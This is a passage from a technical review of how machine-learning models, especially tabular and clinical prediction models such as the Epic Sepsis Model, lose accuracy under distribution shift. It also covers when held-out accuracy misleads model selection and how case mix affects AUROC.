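| Home credit line | 0.03 | ResNet (74.8%, 43.1%) | CatBoost (72.7%, 58.2%) |
| Voting | −0.18 | XGBoost (89.8%, 85.1%) | plain neural network (89.2%, 86.0%) |

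The relationship within a task therefore ranges from nearly perfect to absent, much as it does in WhyShift. Sampling error explains part of the weakness. The voting task has only 520 held-out records, and the nine methods' accuracies at home, from 87.7% to 89.8%, differ by less than the margin of error on each. The credit task has only 278, too few for a developer to have foreseen how the ranking would change in the target. The most accurate method at home, a neural network called ResNet, did no better in the target than always predicting the source's more common outcome, while CatBoost, two points behind at home, was 15 points ahead.

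Even so, choosing by held-out accuracy usually worked well. On every task except credit, the method with the highest held-out accuracy, or any method tied for it, came within one point of the best of the nine in the target. This is partly because the nine methods performed so similarly that almost any reasonable choice would have been fine, and on the sepsis and blood lead tasks they were practically identical. On the same tasks, however, accuracy fell by between about one point and over 30 points from the held-out data to the target. Held-out scores were therefore usually a good way to pick a model, but they were often badly wrong as forecasts of its accuracy in the target.

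The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about the cause of the gaps. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and their measure of concept shift, and suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift may drive whatever prevalence does not explain. But their measure of concept shift trains a neural network on the source and compares its internal activations on source and target records, without using the target's outcomes. It therefore detects changes in the features, and would have been practically zero in the heart hospital. This partly explains its correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. The other reason is that two intensive-care tasks have values in the tens of billions on both scales and dominate the calculation. DISDE does use target outcomes, so Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift prevails is better supported.

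### Tabular foundation models under shift

Both benchmarks predate the foundation models that now lead on ordinary tables. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2, an early leader among these models, with six other methods on nine datasets drawn from TableShift and WhyShift. They ranked the methods on accuracy, AUROC and two measures that give more weight to the rarer class, and the average rank was 2.00 for CatBoost, 2.25 for XGBoost and 4.25 for TabPFN v2. XGBoost did better than TabPFN v2 under both concept and covariate shift, but by less under covariate shift. They capped the training data at 50,000 rows because of TabPFN v2's limits, and several newer versions have since replaced it, so it is unclear from this result how the current versions compare.

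Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models, including TabPFN v3 and TabFM, with default settings on three TableShift tasks: voting, blood lead and the home credit line. They report that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, least on voting and most on blood lead. These losses are small compared with the accuracy losses in TableShift, as we would expect if much of the accuracy loss comes from changes in prevalence, which AUROC ignores.

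The study's results section states that every model did worse on the target in every task, but it also reports negative losses for some models, meaning they did slightly better on the target. The safer reading is that most models lost a little AUROC and a few gained. The study also compares models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on synthetic ones, but it lists TabFM as trained on real data in one place and on synthetic data in another, so the comparison is hard to use.

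Loza and colleagues conclude that models with better held-out AUROC tend to have better target AUROC, as in TableShift. This did not hold within the credit task, where held-out AUROCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 and two versions of the TabICL model had the best target AUROCs after middling held-out ones. With 278 held-out records, the uncertainty on each AUROC is around 0.07 either way, so the held-out ranking there was mostly noise. On the blood lead task, the TabPFN models led in both populations. TabFM and LimiX have no voting results because they needed too much compute to run on that table.

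*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two foundation models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, on 14 shifted datasets, half of them ordinary tables and half made from images or text. Changes in accuracy ranged from benign to catastrophic, and neither a model's type nor its leaderboard rank rules out a bad result. The study's main weakness here is that it has no tree ensemble for comparison, so it can't show whether foundation models keep their lead over boosted trees under shift. The earlier evidence on tasks with unseen groups, from *Beyond IID* and the report on TabPFN-3.5, was mixed.

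### A smoother kind of model

Trees predict a constant value within each leaf, so a model that fits smooth curves might predict better in regions without training data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested this by comparing LightGBM, which uses trees, with an additive model, which sums smooth functions of single columns and pairs of columns. The data were regression tables, so performance is measured by $R^2$, here the share of the variation in the outcome that a model predicts.

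They made the shifts deliberately hard by using a search program to choose each test set. The program picked a connected region from the middle of the dataset, looking for one where a simpler model, usually one that copies the outcomes of the nearest training records, failed badly. They then dropped datasets on which both the additive model and LightGBM did very badly or the shift had no real effect, which left 22. The additive model's $R^2$ fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of them, and the average difference between the two drops was 0.247 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488).

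Two datasets account for over 60% of that average. On one, a table of laptop prices, LightGBM's $R^2$ fell by 2.7, which can happen because $R^2$ is negative when a model does worse than predicting the mean. Without those two datasets, the average difference is about 0.10. The choice of regions may also have favoured the additive model. Trees and nearest-neighbour models both predict by averaging nearby training records, so if one predicts poorly where there is a gap in the training data, the other is likely to as well.

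The comparison is also between drops rather than final scores. A model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 drops less than one that falls from 0.90 to 0.65, but the second is still the better choice for the new data.

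## When higher held-out accuracy goes with worse results elsewhere

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models. One uses a feature that gives the right answer for 80% of cases in every population. The other uses a shortcut, meaning a feature that is associated with the outcome only because of some local circumstance. The shortcut gives the right answer for 90% of cases in the population that supplied the training and test data, but only 60% elsewhere. The shortcut model therefore scores 10 points higher on held-out data, and a larger test set would only make the developer more certain of the wrong choice. In a new population, the shortcut model scores 20 points lower.

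Training one model on both features does not solve the problem. If the two outcomes are equally common and the features make their errors independently, the features disagree on 26 of every 100 cases at home. The shortcut is right on 18 of those 26, so the most accurate rule there always follows the shortcut. Elsewhere the features disagree on 44 of every 100 cases, and the stable feature is right on 32 of those 44.

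A family of models could follow the shortcut on some share of cases and the stable feature on the rest. Each extra 10% of cases decided by the shortcut raises held-out accuracy by one point and lowers accuracy elsewhere by two, so plotting one accuracy against the other gives a straight line that slopes down. The slope depends on how reliable the shortcut is elsewhere. If it were still right for 85% of cases there, the shortcut model would lose five points and remain the better choice.

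### Clinicians' actions as a shortcut

Doctors order tests and treatments when they suspect an illness, and hospital databases store those orders like any other data. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a model can score well by inferring from these orders what doctors already suspect. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to published results for models that used the full record.

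An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model used hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Yang and colleagues note that leaving out predictions also changes the mix of patients, so we can't attribute the whole drop to clinicians' actions. A newer version did much better on a similar test, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before the restriction and 0.80 to 0.90 after it.

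An order is already in the record when the early model makes its prediction, so using it is not data leakage in the usual sense. A random split can't reveal that the model depends on doctors' ordering habits, because the same doctors treat the training and held-out patients. Those habits may differ at another hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that the timing and type of medication and laboratory orders vary between clinicians and regions. If a hospital ran a test on every patient at admission, an order for that test would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried.

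Other columns can work the same way, and *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) lists documentation habits and proxies for resource use. It adds that a model that can detect when a record was made can also infer how much follow-up was available. Shorter follow-up leaves less time to record a death, so the date alone can look like a predictor of survival.

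The sepsis results concern one model at a time, but researchers have to compare many models on the same shift to find out whether better held-out scores go with worse scores elsewhere.

### Label noise and irrelevant features

Such a relationship can arise from many weak features as well as from one strong shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that fit their training records perfectly, including records with wrong labels. The informative features cannot explain a wrong label, so the model has to memorise it using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the outcome. The weights on those features do little harm on data from the training distribution, but they can cause errors if a shift changes the features.

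They prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. In their setting the informative features determine the outcome completely, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. The bound needs three conditions:

- The classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, and the size of each weight is between $\tau$ and $M$, so none of them is negligible.
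- On average, the shift pushes against those weights, lowering the total by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
- Cases that the classifier calls positive have totals of at most $C$, which is small enough ($C \le \tau\gamma k$) for the push to overturn them.

If the shift in each feature varies independently around its average with a spread of $\sigma$, the chance that a positive case falls on the wrong side after the shift is at least

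$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

Suppose a classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1, an average push of 0.25 against it, and a spread of 1, and that totals are no higher than 1. The shift lowers the average total by 2.5, and the bound is about 67%. With only ten such features, the average total would drop by 0.25, the third condition would fail, and most cases with a total near 1 would keep their class.

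When some training labels are wrong, more data can make a classifier less accurate under distribution shift. A larger training set helps the model learn the informative feature better, which raises held-out accuracy. But it also contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the model puts weight on more nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with 300 features, only one of them informative, and flipped 20% of the training labels. With a larger training set, accuracy rose on the source distribution and fell on the shifted one. With clean labels, it rose on both.

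Sanyal and colleagues simulated a harsh shift. For each trained model, they moved every nuisance feature by 0.25 on average in the direction that hurt that model. As they turned the shift towards a direction unrelated to the model's weights, the positive relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy returned. In Miller and colleagues' simplified setting, the shift was in a random direction and had little effect when there were many features. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a shift exactly unrelated to a model's weights is very unlikely, and that partial alignment is enough to disrupt the relationship. Neither calculation shows how closely real shifts align with a model's nuisance weights, which has to be measured.

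The tests on real data used images. In one, small neural networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the digit's colour matched the label more often in training than in the shifted test images. Held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell.

The other test used satellite photographs of five kinds of site, with 90% of the training images following a fixed pairing between region and label. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks and mislabelled training images with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the target images. The relationship was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and more weakly positive for networks that did not fit every noisy label. With noisy labels but no pairing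 between region and label, there was almost no relationship. On these images, then, the inverse relationship appeared only when the training data had both a shortcut and heavy label noise, and the network memorised the noise.

### Inverse patterns during training

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher held-out accuracy sometimes went with lower accuracy under shift, even without added noise. They used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, in which models must recognise tumours. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between the two accuracies on this kind of task.

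One study took ten copies of an image network that differed in their random starting points, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Ten random restarts for each copy brought the total to 1,000 models. Within nearly every copy, held-out accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in held-out accuracy were so small that some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

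The pattern was much clearer in a further 24,000 models. Teney and colleagues trained these in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two models in a group relied on the same features, which produced a wider range of home accuracies. In this larger set, target accuracy rose with home accuracy up to a point and then fell.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten copies together, the downward slopes inside each copy disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, with nearly equal held-out accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital. Studies that compare one finished model per design would get the same result.

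On five more datasets, they recorded held-out and target accuracy after every training pass and found inverse relationships of varying strength on four. One of the four was a set of bird photographs in which the background is a shortcut for identifying the type of bird. There, the pass with the best held-out accuracy was usually a poor place to stop training for target accuracy. They conclude that researchers who select models by held-out accuracy can't discover that other models would have done better on the target, because they have already discarded those models.

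### Good averages that hide bad subsets

Across a set of models, higher held-out accuracy can go with higher accuracy on a target population as a whole but lower accuracy on part of it. Suppose a shortcut misleads models on 30% of target cases. One model is right on 80% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the misleading ones, or 74% overall. A second model, with higher held-out accuracy, is right on 90% of the ordinary cases and 45% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 76.5%, even though it does worse on nearly a third of the population.

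*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets without knowing in advance what their cases have in common.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
2. For every target example, note which models classify it correctly.
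3. Fix a subset size, and search for the examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their held-out accuracy.
4. Recompute the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

Here, a correlation of −0.3 or below counts as an inverse relationship. The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold in each of seven settings. All the settings used images except the one on online comments.

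| Dataset | Models predict | Target examples | Largest inverse subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | tumour tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | tumour tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
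| Terra Incognita | animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, home and target accuracy correlated at 0.86 over the whole target set but at −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest.

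Some of the controls support the inverse relationship that OODSelect finds. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. On the examples that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so OODSelect does more than collect hard cases. The inverse relationship weakened but persisted when the search and the check used models from different network families.

The correlation concerns average accuracy over the subset, so the table does not show that better models are worse for 77% of X-ray patients. The search leaves out the examples on which better models gain most, and a minority of strongly inverse cases can then pull down the average over the rest. Wrong labels could also contribute, because a better model disagrees with them more often than a poor model does, and this analysis cannot distinguish that from the effect of a shortcut. Software usually extracts the labels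 of large X-ray collections from radiologists' reports, so some labels will be wrong. The low correlation on the most misclassified examples does not rule out an effect of wrong labels, because poor models may agree with a wrong label by chance.

### Whether the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts

Domain generalisation researchers try to build models for populations absent from training, and they measure progress on a few collections of shifted datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these datasets can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts.

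In the two-feature example, if a benchmark's target data came from a place where the shortcut is still right 85% of the time, the shortcut model would score higher, and a method that had learned to ignore the shortcut would appear not to help. That method would score higher only if the shortcut were right less than 80% of the time. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals dependence on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with a strong upward line therefore doesn't include the harmful shifts.

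*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, show the line, meaning that models with higher held-out accuracy also tend to do better on shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a 2019 study of lung images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated. The first paper recommends preferring datasets without the line and no longer averaging results across datasets. Its final version also suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

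A good deal of evidence supports plain training, which minimises average error on the source records and makes no adjustment for shift. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They found that carefully implemented plain training matched the best results on all seven. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes the lesson of that work as being that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. TableShift found a similar pattern on tabular data, where no method designed for shift consistently beat boosted trees.

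Both sides accept these results, since Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also say that plain training often gets the highest target accuracy. They disagree about what the results mean. Plain training with selection by held-out accuracy is a sound default if benchmark shifts resemble the ones that models meet in use. But if the benchmarks omit the shifts that break shortcuts, success on them is little evidence of how a model will perform in a hospital where a shortcut fails. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* gives some support to the second reading. It reports that direct measurements of covariate and concept shift for NICO++, a later benchmark, showed that the older datasets covered only a narrow range.

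If we choose only datasets where held-out accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under shift, we can't use them to estimate how often it is a poor guide in practice. Such datasets suit a researcher who wants to know whether a new algorithm avoids shortcuts. But a hospital that wants to know whether the model with the best held-out score will probably be the best one in its wards needs a representative sample of real shifts.

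Plain training also does better partly because the alternatives lack information about which feature is stable. Data from a single source population doesn't show that the 80% feature is stable and the 90% feature is a shortcut. A developer with records from several hospitals could notice that the shortcut's reliability varies between them, and one with clinical knowledge might suspect the shortcut from the start.

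### How far the image results apply to tables

Nearly all of the evidence for inverse patterns comes from images, with a little from text. The sepsis model is a tabular example of a shortcut, but that comparison is between two ways of scoring one model. The clearest tabular results covering many models come from TableShift and WhyShift. Some of these show no relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift, but none of the TableShift tasks examined in the previous section shows a clear inverse one.

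The mechanism can also operate in tables, though. It requires a column whose link to the outcome is stronger in the training distribution than elsewhere, and concept shift is common in tables. Whether label noise adds to the danger probably depends on the model and the table. Boosted trees that stop early don't fit every wrong label, but the deep trees in a random forest nearly do. A table with nine columns also has far fewer nuisance features than one with thousands of gene measurements. These are guesses extrapolated from a theory of linear classifiers.

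Teney and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat on boosted trees, with the number of trees in place of the number of training passes. A developer with some labelled target records could score the ensemble on them after every 50 trees. Accuracy on the target records might peak well before accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

*Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025), which did use tables, shows another way a plot of home and target accuracy can mislead. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers used the census income task and trained on California. They turned each row into a sentence and used a language model to convert it into a text embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Earlier work had suggested that embeddings help under concept shift. They then trained the same 934 model settings on the original table and on embeddings from four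 language models.

Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, predicting the same class for everyone. In one family of neural networks designed for worst-case populations, 125 of 203 settings (61.6%) collapsed fully or almost fully on both California and Puerto Rico, although all 203 gave normal predictions when trained on the original table. Some random forest settings also collapsed on the original table.

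A collapsed model that predicts a low income for everyone is right for 62.0% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans, because those are the shares of people with low incomes. All collapsed models therefore land on the same point of the plot, which raises $R^2$. For example, suppose 125 models are at that point and the other 78 are scattered around 80% accuracy in California and 75% in Puerto Rico, with standard deviations of 2 and 8 points and no relationship between the two. The $R^2$ of all 203 would be about 0.65, and the fitted line would slope down. This would look like strong evidence of an inverse relationship, although accuracy in California would not predict accuracy in Puerto Rico among the working models.

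Accuracy in Puerto Rico also made the collapsed models look good. They scored 89.4%, well above the 71.4% of the best XGBoost model in Liu and colleagues' test on the same census task, though the samples differ. Mattioli and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting macro F1. This metric gives each class a score that combines the share of its members the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right, then averages the two scores. A model that never predicts a high income scores zero on the high-income class. Plotting macro F1 helps, but the collapsed models still fall on a single point and still inflate $R^2$, so a developer should remove them before fitting any line.

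The choice of language model mattered more in Puerto Rico than one would expect from held-out accuracy. The table below gives results for a small neural network with the same settings on all four embeddings.

| Embedding | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Puerto Rico | Macro F1, Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | 82.8% | 88.0% | 69.6% |
| SFR | 82.4% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| e5 | 81.9% | 90.1% | 56.7% |
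| Linq | 78.7% | 66.6% | 55.5% |

The four versions differ in accuracy by at most about four points in California but by as much as 23 points in Puerto Rico. The e5 version is the most accurate in Puerto Rico, but it is less than a point more accurate than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone, and its macro F1 is 13 points lower than those of Zeta and SFR. Mattioli and colleagues present the work as exploratory, and it covers one prediction task in six places.

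## What happens to clinical models in other hospitals and later years

Researchers have built over a thousand clinical prediction models from tables of patient data and tested many of them on patients from other places or later years. These tests involve ordinary shifts rather than shifts built or selected for a benchmark. For these tests, researchers usually report AUROC, which does not vary with prevalence as the accuracy gaps on TableShift's hospital tasks did.

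### The usual size of the drop

A 2015 review of risk prediction models found a median change in AUROC of −0.05 between development and external validation. A registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston lists 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease, which predict outcomes such as stroke or death after heart surgery. A search in March 2017 found no external test for 807 of them (58%). The other 575 had 2,030 tests between them, but these were very unevenly distributed, with 94 for a single model, the Logistic EuroSCORE for heart surgery.

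The median AUROC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in the external tests. The researchers who analysed the registry expressed each change as a share of the model's original lead over chance:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{old}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} - 0.5}.$$

By this measure, a fall from 0.77 to 0.73 is a loss of 15%. The median loss across all tests was 11%. Clinicians rated how closely the new patients resembled the old ones, based on the care setting, the inclusion criteria, the treatments, the era and the length of follow-up. The median loss was 4% for closely related patients, 9% for related ones and 17% for distantly related ones. In a quarter of the tests on distantly related patients, the loss was more than 42%, and in another quarter there was no loss.

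A change of population explains only part of this loss. A published development AUROC is often measured on the patients used to fit the model, so a held-out test would have revealed part of the drop. The registry's models are also nearly all regressions, so these figures are weak evidence about tree ensembles.

A clinical model's performance in one external test is a weak guide to its performance in the next. Across external tests, the AUROC of the Logistic EuroSCORE ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.90. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* collected 245 external tests of 18 models for patients with traumatic brain injury and found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.94.

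### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, discussed in the previous section as an example of a possible shortcut. Epic Systems, whose electronic record software covers about 41% of the US inpatient market, released the first version in 2018. The model gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

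Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 7% of them with sepsis, and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, and its margin above 0.5 was 50% to 61% smaller than in Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

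The gap probably had more to do with the definition of sepsis than with the patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, points to the outcome that Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities. The same patient record could therefore count as sepsis under one definition and not the other, which has the same effect as concept shift. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a newer diagnostic study of a different, locally trained deployment in one northeastern US health system, found that the model's AUROC,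 precision and warning time varied substantially with the definition.

Epic disputed the Michigan result. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment. The threshold argument partly answers the complaint about too many alerts, but it cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers considered this a poor yield, at 7% of all sepsis cases, while Epic described them as patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

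*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The table shows the five models with more than one study.

| Epic model | External cohorts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Range across cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
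| Deterioration Index | 15 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 11 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The sepsis average of 0.65 comes from three studies with 922,754 patients, and nine of its 11 cohorts are hospitals in a single network. Its 95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70, describes the average hospital. The range across hospitals, from nearly useless to mediocre, matters more to a hospital about to start using the model. The Deterioration Index, which predicts events such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care, lost almost no performance on average. Like the sepsis model, it is a regression, so model type can't explain the sepsis model's failure. Patel and colleagues add that hospitals may be less likely to publish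 poor results, in which case the pooled figures are too high.

Epic replied this time that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. A spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and had passed an independent validation in four health systems. That is a fair reply about the new model, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one, compared with 95 using the new one.

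### The second version, tuned to each hospital

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the validation that Epic cited. It tests the version released in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, at four health systems. Each system first tuned the new version on its own past patients and then used it live, while the old version ran silently in the background. The study covers 227,091 patient encounters. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.

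| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | one academic centre | one academic centre | six academic and community hospitals | one safety-net hospital |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
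| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, a regression, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new version, a tree ensemble, beat it at all four sites. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trees, because Epic also trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis and each site tuned it. The tuning used patients from the hospital where the model was tested, so the study measures performance on later patients there and cannot show how a model fitted elsewhere would perform.

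Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the new version without tuning at three hospitals around Boston and did not show clinicians the scores. Its AUROC over 31,951 hospital stays was 0.86, well within the range of the tuned models.

However, when the researchers scored the same predictions another way, the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62. The first method used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards any false alarms that a septic patient set off earlier. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis left after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, and so had little time to produce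 a high score. The second method takes the highest recent score at every hour of the stay and checks whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. Counted this way, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, up from six. When the researchers also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

Changing the scoring method thus lowered the same model's AUROC by 0.24 on the same patients, several times the usual drop from moving to another hospital. Comparing an external AUROC with a developer's figure is of little use unless both were calculated the same way.

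### How case mix changes AUROC

The model did best at the sites with the least sepsis. One explanation is case mix (the spread of easy and hard patients), which can change AUROC even if every predicted risk stays correct.

Suppose a model sorts the patients in an emergency department into three groups, with risks of 2%, 20% and 60%, and that these risks are exactly right. The low group holds 70% of patients, the middle group 20% and the high group 10%. Write $r_i$ for patient $i$'s risk. In a random pair, the chance that patient $i$ is sick and patient $j$ is healthy is $r_i(1-r_j)$. AUROC is the share of this probability that falls on pairs where the sick patient has the higher risk, with ties counting half:

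$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} r_i(1-r_j)\left[\mathbf{1}(r_i > r_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(r_i = r_j)\right]}{\sum_{i \neq j} r_i(1-r_j)}.$$

In the emergency department, the AUROC is 0.87. If the hospital admits everyone in the middle- and high-risk groups but only one in 21 of the low-risk group, the low, middle and high groups make up 10%, 60% and 30% of patients on the wards. The AUROC there is 0.74, and accuracy at a threshold of 50% falls from 90.6% to 75.8%. Every patient's predicted risk is still exactly right, and no other model using the same information could do better. Both figures fall because most of the low-risk patients, who were easy to tell from the sick, were sent home.

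A hospital can also use the formula to check for this effect, by entering the model's predicted risks for its own patients and calculating the AUROC to expect if those risks are right. If the observed AUROC is lower, case mix does not explain all of the drop. The registry's researchers could not do this because the calculation needs each patient's predicted risk, and they had access only to published summaries.

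The sepsis results are consistent with a case-mix effect. In the Boston data, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, among whom sepsis was ten times as common. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the two academic centres did worse because their patients were more complex and more often developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than an infection already present at admission. In the nine-hospital network, the first version's AUROC also tended to be lower where sepsis was more common, with a correlation of −0.80. But two hospitals, with sepsis in 12% of admissions and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, account for almost all of this correlation, and among the other seven it is about −0.2. AUROCs that close to chance probably have other causes too.

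### How calibration fails while AUROC holds

The reverse also happens, as it did in the outbreak hospital. Suppose a second emergency department has pure label shift and the odds of the disease are half as high, so 6.0% of patients have it instead of 11.4%. The odds halve for every patient, and the true risks in the three groups become 1%, 11% and 43%. The groups keep the same order and the AUROC is still 0.87, but the model predicts 97 cases per 1,000 patients and only 60 occur. A doctor who treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50% would treat the whole high group, although its true risk is 43%.

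This error is easy to correct. Halving the odds subtracts $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from each patient's log-odds, so subtracting the same number from every predicted log-odds restores calibration. Estimating this number requires some outcomes from the new hospital, but far fewer than retraining does.

*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested six existing models of the risk of developing high blood pressure on 17,852 people from HUNT, a Norwegian health survey. The Framingham model, a regression from the United States, had an AUROC of about 0.79, similar to that of models newly built on the Norwegian data. But all six overestimated the risk. At some decision thresholds, acting on the Framingham predictions would have done more harm than treating nobody. Simple recalibration left the Framingham model's AUROC unchanged but made it nearly as useful as the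 best new model.

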